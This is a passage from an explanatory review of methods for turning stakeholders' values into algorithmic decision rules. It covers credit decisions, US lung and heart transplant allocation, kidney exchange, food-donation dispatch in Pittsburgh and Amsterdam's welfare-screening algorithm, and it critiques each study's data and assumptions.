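Strategies that used only the prediction, or served only one party, tended to be more accurate, but they did worse on demographic parity and recommended a narrower range of actions. The conflict grew when the researchers made the parties more selfish, so that the bank valued a loan only if it expected full repayment and the applicant wanted approval regardless. Better prediction models and more training data made the single-purpose strategies more accurate and profitable, but did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared. The paper reports these results mainly in charts, as averages over four runs.

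The improvement in parity is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the regulator's rewards to favour access to credit for vulnerable groups, and a compromise that takes account of those rewards should narrow the gap. The comparison does show that the rules carry the regulator's preference into the decisions, which better predictions alone do not do.

Vineis and colleagues also applied the rules to a trial of home visits for infants, with a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent as the parties. A strategy that maximised the children's total cognitive scores recommended visits for every family, but the provider also has to manage costs and might not accept this.

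The framework picks a winner by rescaling each measure so that the worst strategy in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then taking a weighted average. As with normalised utilities, the winner can therefore depend on which other strategies are compared, even ones nobody would choose. Suppose strategy X is 80 per cent accurate with a 10-point gap in approval rates, and Y is 76 per cent accurate with a 4-point gap. With equal weights they tie. Adding a strategy with 60 per cent accuracy and a 10-point gap makes Y win by 0.9 to 0.5. Adding one with 76 per cent accuracy and a 30-point gap instead makes X win by 0.88 to 0.5. A lender can avoid the problem by fixing the best and worst values of each measure before it runs the comparison.

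### When randomised rules do better

In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) plot every rule on a chart of the operator's utility against a social planner's, so that stakeholders can see the available trade-offs before debating them and choosing a rule. The planner's utility depends on how the decision subjects fare. An egalitarian planner wants the smallest gap between the groups' average utilities, while a Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, wants the lowest group average to be as high as possible (maximin).

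The researchers compare ordinary cut-offs with rules that approve people at random near the cut-off. If s is an applicant's predicted chance of repaying, the chance of approval is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − γ)))

Here γ is the midpoint and β sets how steeply the chance of approval rises around it. With γ = 0.5 and β = 10, applicants with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have approval chances of 27, 50 and 73 per cent. A very large β turns the formula back into a cut-off.

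Randomising between two rules can help when their gaps favour opposite groups, because the gaps cancel on average. Suppose one rule earns the lender 100 and leaves group A 6 units better off than group B, while another earns 80 and leaves B 2 units better off than A. Using the first rule a quarter of the time and the second otherwise earns 85 on average and reduces the expected gap to zero. This mixture is better than the second rule for both the lender and the planner.

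Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues prove that mixing rules improves the available trade-offs exactly when the frontier of fixed rules curves unfavorably for the planner's objective. They argue, less rigorously, that this happens for an egalitarian planner when the operator gains much more from a good decision than it loses from a bad one. For a Rawlsian planner, the operator's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

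The tests used two simulated datasets and three real ones. The table shows what share of the area between the worst and best observed outcomes each frontier covers, for an egalitarian planner and for a rule that treats both groups alike. A larger share means better trade-offs to choose from.

| Dataset | Cut-offs, training | Randomised, training | Cut-offs, new cases | Randomised, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
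| Simulated credit | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Simulated hiring | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| German credit | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Home Credit | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

For a Rawlsian planner, randomising changed the share by at most 0.02 on any dataset. On the German data, most of the egalitarian gain disappeared on new cases. The prediction model's accuracy fell from 98 per cent in training to 72 per cent on new cases, so the rules had partly fitted chance patterns in a dataset of only 1,000 people.

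A separate fixed cut-off for each group covered far more of the area than randomising a shared rule did. On new cases it covered 0.63 of the area for German credit, 0.94 for Home Credit and 0.98 for the sepsis patients. But it requires the operator to use group membership in its decisions, which the law may forbid, so randomising is mainly of interest to operators who cannot use group membership.

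The credit results also depend on an assumption that few lenders would accept. The researchers set the operator's loss from a default at 1 per cent of the loan in the German data and 0.1 per cent in Home Credit. A lender that charges 10 per cent interest and recovers half of a defaulted loan loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. When the researchers varied the ratio of gain to loss in the simulated credit data, randomising brought no improvement unless the gain exceeded the loss. These results suggest that an ordinary lender would benefit little from randomising, and it would have to tell some applicants that they lost a draw.

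### Invented stakeholders and old records

The researchers in these three studies did not ask any banks, patients or regulators what they wanted. Rahman and colleagues describe their stakeholders' preferences as "hypothetical but literature-informed", and Vineis and colleagues wrote theirs as simple rules with random noise added. For the hiring data, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues chose utilities partly so that neither side would dominate, which guarantees a non-trivial trade-off. The studies therefore show how an algorithm responds to given preferences, but not whether real stakeholders disagree in this way or would accept the compromise.

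The records are also old. The German credit data date from 1994 or earlier, and the sepsis patients were in hospital between 2001 and 2012. Loan records lack outcomes for refused applicants, so testing a rule that would approve some of them requires guessing whether they would have repaid.

The tests also made no real lending decisions, so no applicant lost a loan, complained or changed how they applied in response. A lender could partly address these limitations cheaply by repeating the tests with utilities learned from its own applicants and staff, then running the chosen rule alongside its present one without acting on its results. To learn how people respond to a refusal, the lender would need a trial with real decisions.

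### Method families against the criteria

In the table, "proved" means that a guarantee follows from a theorem or the method's definition, sometimes under strong assumptions. "Can fail" means that a proof, example or test shows a failure. "Measured" covers both simulations and data from people. The last column counts only randomised comparisons among people who lost.

| Method | Questions | Held-out answers | Own loss | Pareto | Minorities | Rescaling | Misreporting | Explanation |
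|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands about pairs of people | Proved | Untested | Untested | Untested | Can fail | Proved | Untested | Untested |
| Sum, maximin or Nash welfare | Proved | Measured | Measured | Proved, except maximin | Can fail for the sum | Proved for Nash only | Can fail | Untested |
| Borda on predicted votes | Untested | Measured | Measured | Proved | Can fail | Proved | Can fail | Untested |
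| Angular mean | Untested | Untested | Measured | Proved | Proved | Proved | Can fail | Untested |
| Median of weights | Proved | Untested | Untested | Untested | Can fail | Untested | Proved | Untested |
| Proportional voting over time | Untested | Untested | Measured | Untested | Proved | Proved | Untested | Untested |
| Portfolios | Not needed | Not needed | Proved for the objectives covered | Untested | Can fail | Untested | Untested | Untested |

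## Organ allocation in the United States

Organ allocation is the field where value judgements collected from patients, clinicians and the public have come closest to setting a national rule. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules a computer uses to rank American patients for each donated organ. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees OPTN. Before redesigning the ranking for lungs, OPTN asked people which priorities should count for more, and their answers helped shape the score used to rank lung patients since March 2023.

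### A single score for lungs

The old rules sorted patients into 36 classes and offered a lung to everyone in one class before moving on to the next. One boundary lay 250 nautical miles from the donor hospital. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, point out that a patient 249 miles away with the donor's blood type came ahead of a much sicker patient 251 miles away whose blood type was compatible but not identical.

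The new system, continuous distribution, has no such boundaries. Each patient gets a rating between 0 and 1 on every attribute, and the composite allocation score is

score = Σ (weight of the attribute) × (patient's rating)

The weights add up to 100 points and cover five goals:

- **Waiting-list survival.** Patients less likely to survive the next year without a transplant get more points.
- **Survival after transplant.** Patients expected to live longer in the five years after surgery get more points.
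- **Biology.** Patients whose blood type, height or antibodies make a match harder get more points.
- **Access.** Patients under 18 and people who once donated an organ themselves get extra points.
- **Efficiency.** Patients closer to the donor hospital get more points.

### From comparisons to weights

To help set the weights, OPTN surveyed people using the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Someone might say, for example, that survival after transplant is twice as important as urgency and six times as important as efficiency, and that urgency is four times as important as efficiency. With three attributes, the standard calculation puts these ratios in a table, takes the geometric mean of each row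 and scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| | Survival after transplant | Urgency | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after transplant | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 59% |
| Urgency | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 32% |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 | 9% |

These answers are slightly inconsistent, since the first two imply that urgency is three times as important as efficiency, not four times. The method spreads the discrepancy over all the weights.

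*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part in the exercise. Of these, 44 per cent were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients or recipients' relatives. The average participant spent eight minutes on it. OPTN's lung committee also answered the questions, and its members then met to hear one another's views before answering again (OPTN, 2020).

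For comparison, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) fitted a points system to the rankings that the old rules produced (*A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*). The table shows their estimates, the survey results and the official weights.

| Attribute | Old rules | Committee | Community | From 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
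| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Prior living donor | – | 9% | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

(Alcorn's table has 10 per cent for the committee's weight on biology, but the other figures add up only if it is 19.)

The 81 per cent figure for distance under the old rules is partly an artefact of comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, proximity still counted most, but for far less than 81 per cent. The survey has a related weakness, because nobody can say how much distance should matter compared with blood type without knowing how large a difference in distance is meant.

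The community column weights six groups of participants equally, but they disagreed. Staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Only transplant hospital professionals put medical urgency first. When asked to divide 100 per cent between urgency and survival after transplant, the general public gave urgency 36 per cent and the hospital professionals gave it 56 per cent. In the previous lung score, urgency's share was 67 per cent. Patients also disagreed among themselves, and some chose extreme values on each side.

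The official weights came from a series of simulations, not from averaging survey answers. The committee first simulated four sets of weights, two of them close to the survey results. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then calculated how much each goal could gain from a higher weight. They found, for instance, that raising the weight for children above 30 per cent brought them no further benefit. The committee then simulated six more sets, one of which became the rule. It gives more weight to survival after transplant, and less to prior donors, than either the committee or the community did in the survey.

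The survey most clearly influenced the decision to give equal weights to urgency and survival after transplant, since every group had wanted to move in that direction. Several participants also objected in written comments that one year was too short for judging survival after a transplant, and the committee changed it to five. But no theorem connects the survey answers to the final weights, so the lung score is not provably fair.

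### What happened to lung patients

In the first year, the transplant rate rose by 16 per cent, from 281 to 327 transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*. The combined rate of deaths on the waiting list and removals of patients who had become too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* adds that six-month survival after transplant did not change and that there was no trend by hospital size or region.

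These figures compare the periods before and after the change, so they also reflect other changes, such as new technology and a growing supply of donors. The sickest patients seem to have gained most. RT, a magazine about respiratory care, reports a study in which the most urgent 5 per cent of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the pre-2017 rules. A review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), likewise finds more transplants and fewer deaths, but also longer journeys for organs and remaining disparities.

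Transplant rates for patients with blood type O fell soon after the new score began, which its designers had not expected, and OPTN raised the points for blood type that September. Doctors can ask a review board for extra points when the score does not reflect a patient's condition. OPTN (2024) found that registrations with such a request rose from 169 to 307 in the first year. Monthly requests dropped after the correction for blood type.

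### A new weight for distance, and a pause for other organs

Allocation out of sequence, in which an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the list, became a problem for continuous distribution. HRSA found in October 2025 that it had become more common for lungs since 2023. In November, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and reduce the other weights proportionally. HRSA (2026) announced in May that the change was in force.

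The five-point change is enough to reverse the order of some patients. A full point of rating on distance used to be worth 40 per cent as much as a full point on waiting-list survival, and it is now worth 64 per cent as much. Suppose two adults differ only in that one has a rating 0.2 higher for urgency and the other has a rating 0.4 higher for efficiency. The original weights put the sicker patient ahead by 5 points to 4, but the new weights put the nearer patient ahead by 6 points to 4.7.

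OPTN invited comments until July 2026, after the change had taken effect. Patients and doctors commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* objected that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. One of them, Neeraj Sinha, pointed out that the board had also cut the blood type O points that OPTN had raised to correct its earlier mistake, and that nobody had modelled the combined effect of the successive changes. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) warned of more deaths on the waiting list. RT reports a simulation in which the change affected nearly 24 per cent of the highest-priority candidates, with hard-to-match patients losing more priority. By contrast, LifeLink of Florida, an organisation that recovers organs, supported efforts to strengthen the integrity of allocation. The division resembles the one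 in 2020, when staff of such organisations gave efficiency more weight than any other group did.

The committee had simulated a 15 per cent weight in 2021, with the other weights close to the present ones, and that simulation also predicted fewer deaths than under the rules before 2023. The dispute is therefore over how much of the later improvement patients should give up for easier logistics. Members of the public who took the survey had answered about 10 per cent, but the board could override them because the survey was only advisory.

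The same problem stopped the project for other organs. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the agency told OPTN to pause work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with allocation out of sequence. Kidneys, livers and hearts therefore remain under their older rules. For kidneys and pancreases, the committees had already discussed attributes, rating scales and a first request for simulations, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*. In July 2025, heart committee members expressed "deep concerns" that the pause would endanger patients, according to meeting minutes (OPTN, 2025). By March 2026, an OPTN working group was planning how to reduce allocation out of sequence (OPTN, 2026). OPTN headlines up to November 2026 mention no restart for the other organs.

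### Lay judgements in kidney exchange

Researchers have also tested elicited values in kidney exchange, where patients swap willing but incompatible donors. The standard algorithm maximises the number of transplants, and several plans often tie for the maximum. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, broke these ties using the judgements of lay people recruited on Mechanical Turk.

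The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should and should not affect priority. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the researchers had given it as an example. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, came next, along with general health. They turned these into three contrasts: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. These combine to make eight kinds of patient, and another 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs.

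The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a score p such that

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Patient | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
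| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

If one patient's score is four times another's, people would choose to save the first about 81 per cent of the time, but this does not mean that saving the first is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues therefore did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then looks for the plan with the highest total score among those that achieve that number.

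In simulations of five years of matching, both the standard and the adapted algorithm matched about 62 per cent of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the adapted one matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The outcome depended almost entirely on the order, so estimating the scores more precisely would have made little difference.

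A tie-break can thus halve one group's relative chances without reducing the number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. The participants were not stakeholders and had no medical advice on, for instance, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. The model also merges all 289 people into a single ranking. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses the differences between people that such a ranking leaves out.

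### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

In the lung survey and the kidney study, researchers asked participants how to rank patients. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, by Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, argues that such questions confuse means with ends. It proposes that people say what they want the whole system to achieve, and that an algorithm work out which ranking achieves it.

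Participants in their heart study compared two hypothetical systems on six outcomes. In one question, option B offered 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than option A. But it meant 95 fewer transplants a year within twelve months of listing, and a lower transplant rate for patients from poor communities. The other two outcomes were the transplant rate for biologically hard-to-match patients and the distance hearts travel. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

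The researchers first prove that some assumption about people's preferences is necessary. Suppose we know only that neither of two people objects to an improvement in any outcome. The information needed to find the option with the highest combined utility can then grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. The proof uses options that do well on exactly half the outcomes and score zero on the rest. Each person may accept any collection of these options and reject the others, so finding one that both accept can require information about a large share of them. With 20 outcomes there are 184,756 such options, and each answer to a comparison conveys less than two bits.

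With six outcomes, however, there are only 20, so the theorem is a weaker reason for simplifying the heart study than it sounds. Zilberstein and colleagues go straight from unrestricted preferences to the simplest kind, a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆

Each x is an outcome on a common scale, where higher values are better. This formula cannot represent someone who would reject any system that gave transplants to fewer than half of the patients from poor communities, whatever else it achieved.

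### How the algorithm finds the weights

In the first of the algorithm's two phases, each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose only two outcomes matter and a person prefers a gain of 0.1 on the first to a gain of 0.2 on the second. The first weight must then be more than twice the second, which eliminates two-thirds of the range. The next question splits the remaining range near its middle. This narrows the range quickly at first but can stall before the estimate is precise.

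After at most 30 questions, the second phase takes over. It uses a list of millions of hypothetical outcome profiles, scaled so that the squares of the six numbers add up to 1. Among such profiles, the one a person likes best has the same proportions as that person's weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of the remaining profiles.
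2. Ask the person enough comparisons to put the sample in order.
3. Remove every profile that, given all the answers so far, cannot be meaningfully better than the best one in the sample.

Each round removes at least half the profiles on average. The researchers prove that the final weights are within a chosen distance ε of the true ones, assuming that people answer without mistakes. Not counting the first phase, the expected number of questions grows roughly as d² log²(1/ε), where d is the number of outcomes. In simulations with mistaken answers, the method had 30 per cent less error than a rival that asks close to the theoretical minimum number of questions.

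Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the study, and more than half of them had doctorates. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40. The researchers excluded another 22 people who quit after about eight questions. The results therefore leave out nearly half of those who started, perhaps including people who found it hard or objectionable to trade these outcomes against one another.

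The fitted weights predicted 76 per cent of the answers to ten further questions, or 80 per cent excluding "too close to call" answers. The figure rises to 91 per cent if an answer counts as correct whenever the two options differ by less than 0.1 in predicted utility, but this counts even wrong predictions on close calls as correct.

Half the participants, 13 people, had also explained their choices in writing, so the researchers tested whether language models could use the explanations to predict better. The weighted sum correctly predicted 82.3 per cent of these participants' 130 answers. The best language model predicted 79.2 per cent, or four fewer answers, even though it had also seen the weighted sum's prediction. The results gave no sign that the explanations contained something the weighted sum missed, but the test was too small to rule that out, and at least two of the three language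 models were small.

### From 0.66 to 0.95

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' normalised weights. Years of life gained had the highest average weight at 0.37, followed by waiting-list survival at 0.28, the transplant rate at 0.12, hard-to-match patients at 0.10, poor communities at 0.09 and distance at 0.04. They then used an optimiser with perfect hindsight to find the best allocation for January to March 2019, and trained a neural network to rank patients by imitating it without access to future data. They tested the network in a simulation of April to December 2019 that used real patient and donor records.

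| | Current rules | Most life years | Optimised | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplanted within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate for hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
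| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The last row shows the competitive ratio, which compares each policy's utility with the best possible in hindsight. The current rules reach 0.66 and the optimised policy reaches 0.95. But a policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years reaches 0.92 without a survey. Asking people about their values therefore adds 0.03, mainly by raising the transplant rate for poor communities.

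With the published weights and scales, about 90 per cent of the optimised policy's advantage over the current rules comes from life years. That figure depends on a statistical model's estimates of how long each patient would live with and without a given heart. If the model is wrong about some patients, a policy optimised on its estimates will tend to favour those whose benefit it overestimates. The simulation also cannot show how hospitals would respond to a new rule, and the lung score's problem with out-of-sequence allocation arose from how people acted after the rule changed.

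The ratios, including the current rules' "two-thirds of the best possible", depend on where the scales start. Waiting-list survival is about 87 per cent under every policy, and because its scale starts at 50 per cent, it adds about 0.21 to each utility. Without that shared amount, the ratios would be about 0.39 for the current rules and 0.90 for the optimised policy, though the order would stay the same.

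### What the average weight hides

The average weight for hard-to-match patients is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, at least one participant must have given these patients about a third of the total weight, while many others gave them very little. Averaging produces a moderate priority that few participants may hold. The weights for waiting-list survival also vary widely, with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

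This disagreement matters little for the choice between the current rules and the optimised policy. The optimised policy is at least as good on every outcome except distance, so a participant would need to care far more about distance than about life years to prefer the current rules. The disagreement matters more when choosing between improved policies. Someone who cares only about life years would slightly prefer the policy that maximises them, but hard-to-match patients do worse under that policy than under the current rules. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that other aggregation rules are possible.

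### Whether outcomes are enough

The lung score's history is a reason to ask people about outcomes. People who weighed blood type against distance could not have known that the resulting rule would reduce transplants for patients with type O. Asking them about transplant rates for hard-to-match patients raises that concern directly.

But some notions of fairness concern how the system treats a person, regardless of the totals. Suppose two patients at the same hospital have the same blood type, urgency, expected benefit and background, but one has waited two years longer. Giving the heart to either leaves all six outcomes essentially the same, so the study's answers could not show which patient a respondent would prefer. Under the current heart rules, the patient who has waited longer goes first within each of the 68 tiers.

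Prior living donors are another example. Fewer than ten joined the lung waiting list in the first 18 months of the new score, too few to noticeably change any national average. Optimising for the heart study's goals would give no reason to favour them. OPTN gave them five points, the same number it gave patients with blood type O, for having donated an organ, a past act that would not appear in any list of future results.

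Patients may also want to know why someone else came first. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* says that one advantage of a composite score is that people can see how the attributes are weighed against one another. A lung patient can look up the points. The heart policy would be much harder to explain to the person in second place because it adds a neural network's output to each patient's predicted life years.

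Stakeholders could set limits on how the system may treat individuals, such as a rule that waiting time breaks ties or that prior donors keep their points. An optimiser could then be used to pursue the outcomes people want within those limits. Running the optimiser with and without each limit would show how many life years would be lost by imposing it, and stakeholders could then decide whether to keep it.

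## Food donation and welfare screening

The American transplant network asked people for their priorities and then set the weights itself. A project in Pittsburgh gave stakeholders a more direct role by using a computer model of each person to cast votes on where donated food should go. In Amsterdam, welfare recipients could only comment on a screening algorithm that officials were already developing.

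### A model of each stakeholder

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose a charity for each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) report in *WeBuildAI* that 20 per cent of the charities received 70 per cent of the donations, because dispatchers often chose whichever charity was convenient. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives.

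Lee and colleagues spent a year with 23 participants: three employees of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient charities, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. All but one were white. Charity staff spoke for the people who eat the food, who did not take part because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked.

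Building the models took three steps:

1. **Comparisons.** Each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should get a donation. The charities differed in such things as travel time, local poverty and how long ago they last received food.
2. **Rules.** People who stayed in the study wrote their own scoring rule, with points for each factor, and adjusted it after trying it on a few cases. Thirteen then answered 50 to 100 more comparisons to retrain the first model.
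3. **Choice.** Fifteen people saw both models as unlabelled graphs and picked the one that represented them better.

The model learned from comparisons gives charity x a score μ(x), which is a weighted sum of its characteristics. It assumes that a person's judgement of each charity varies around this score in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / (σ√2))

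where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of σ√2 gives 84 per cent.

Ten people chose the learned model and five chose the rule they had written. For the 14 people with full results, the learned models predicted an average of 83 per cent of their answers to 50 new comparisons, and the written rules predicted 78 per cent. The learned models' accuracy varied more, from 56 to 94 per cent. Many people had retrained their learned model last, which gave it an advantage in matching their current views.

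Lee and colleagues report that one charity worker kept his written rule even though it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. An employee of 412 Food Rescue found that comparisons made her think about daily logistics, so her learned model gave heavy weight to travel time, while her written rule gave heavy weight to income and poverty. She chose the learned model because she found it more practical. The fairness notion recorded for her therefore depended on which format she preferred.

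### Votes of unequal weight

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible charities, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The researchers chose Borda partly because Kahng and colleagues had proved that it tolerates errors in predicted votes. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. The researchers averaged the levels of influence participants proposed for each group and split each group's votes evenly among its members.

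| Group | Participants | Votes | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient charities | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

These weights can change the result. Suppose staff and donors rank a nearby charity first, a second charity next and a distant one in a poor area last, while everyone else ranks them in reverse. With the weights, the nearby charity wins with 114 points, against 100 for the second and 86 for the distant one. With one vote per participant, the distant charity would win with 28 points, against 23 for the second and 18 for the nearby one. Participants gave staff the most votes because staff manage the whole operation, and even the donors thought donors should have the fewest.

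Lee and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to gain by misreporting, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That seems too confident, since a charity in a very poor area would benefit repeatedly from exaggerating the importance of poverty, although it could not gain much with three votes in a hundred.

The dispatcher still makes the final choice from a list of the twelve highest-scoring charities, which shows how each group ranked them. Almost all participants welcomed this, since a dispatcher may know things about a charity that are not in the data.

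### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
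| Gini coefficient of donations | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The algorithm sent food to poorer areas and still shortened the typical trip. It could improve on the dispatchers' choices in both respects because those choices were not Pareto-efficient. Dispatchers tended to pick charities they remembered from recent use. Choosing charities at random gave an even lower Gini coefficient, 0.32, but did not favour those in greater need.

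These results come from a simulation in which no charity could turn food down and no volunteer could decline a trip. The researchers excluded charities that were closed or did not take the type of food on offer, but dispatchers may have known of other obstacles. The simulation also cannot show how much of the improvement came from participation. Lee and colleagues did not test an algorithm that used only the three employees' models, and it might have done as well.

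In interviews, all participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer. The study had no comparison group, and the interviewers had worked with the participants for months. One volunteer trusted 412 Food Rescue less afterwards because its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors she cared about most. She still thought the algorithm was fair, because people had built it together.

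In 2019 the researchers said their next step was to use WeBuildAI in the field. UT Austin's *Current Projects* describes it as research with an international food rescue organisation, including work on how to extend it to more communities. Neither source reports results from daily use, so the evidence that it improves deliveries still comes from the simulation.

### Amsterdam's definition of a fair check

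Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to a city official quoted in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw that the Pulitzer Center republished. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

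It trained a model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to explain. Any application with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results by nationality. A false positive here is an application that the model flagged without good reason.

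| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positives among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positives among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positives among flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city decided to equalise the measure in the second row, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Officials rejected the measure in the last row, by which Dutch applicants were worse off, because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people.

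Equal false positive shares do not give equal protection to people who have done nothing wrong. If p is the proportion of a group whose applications do need investigation, then

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

The figures in the table imply that p was 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. If the city had brought both groups' shares to 13.7 per cent, the false positive rates would have been 26 and 34 per cent. The system would have met the city's definition of fairness, but a non-Dutch applicant with a correct form would still have been more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch one.

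### Reweighting and the pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men.

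To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and that 40 of the first group and 60 of the second needed investigation. Counting each of those 40 as 1.25 people and each of those 60 as 0.83 makes both totals 50. Opposite adjustments to the applicants who needed no investigation keep each group at 100. The model then has less reason to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk. (These figures are invented, but the city changed the weights in the same directions.)

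Reweighting nearly closed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting increased that disparity. The impossibility theorems do not establish Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing one kind of bias always increases another, and a poor model can sometimes improve on several measures at once.

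In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences.

| | More false positives by nationality | More false positives by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, same test | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

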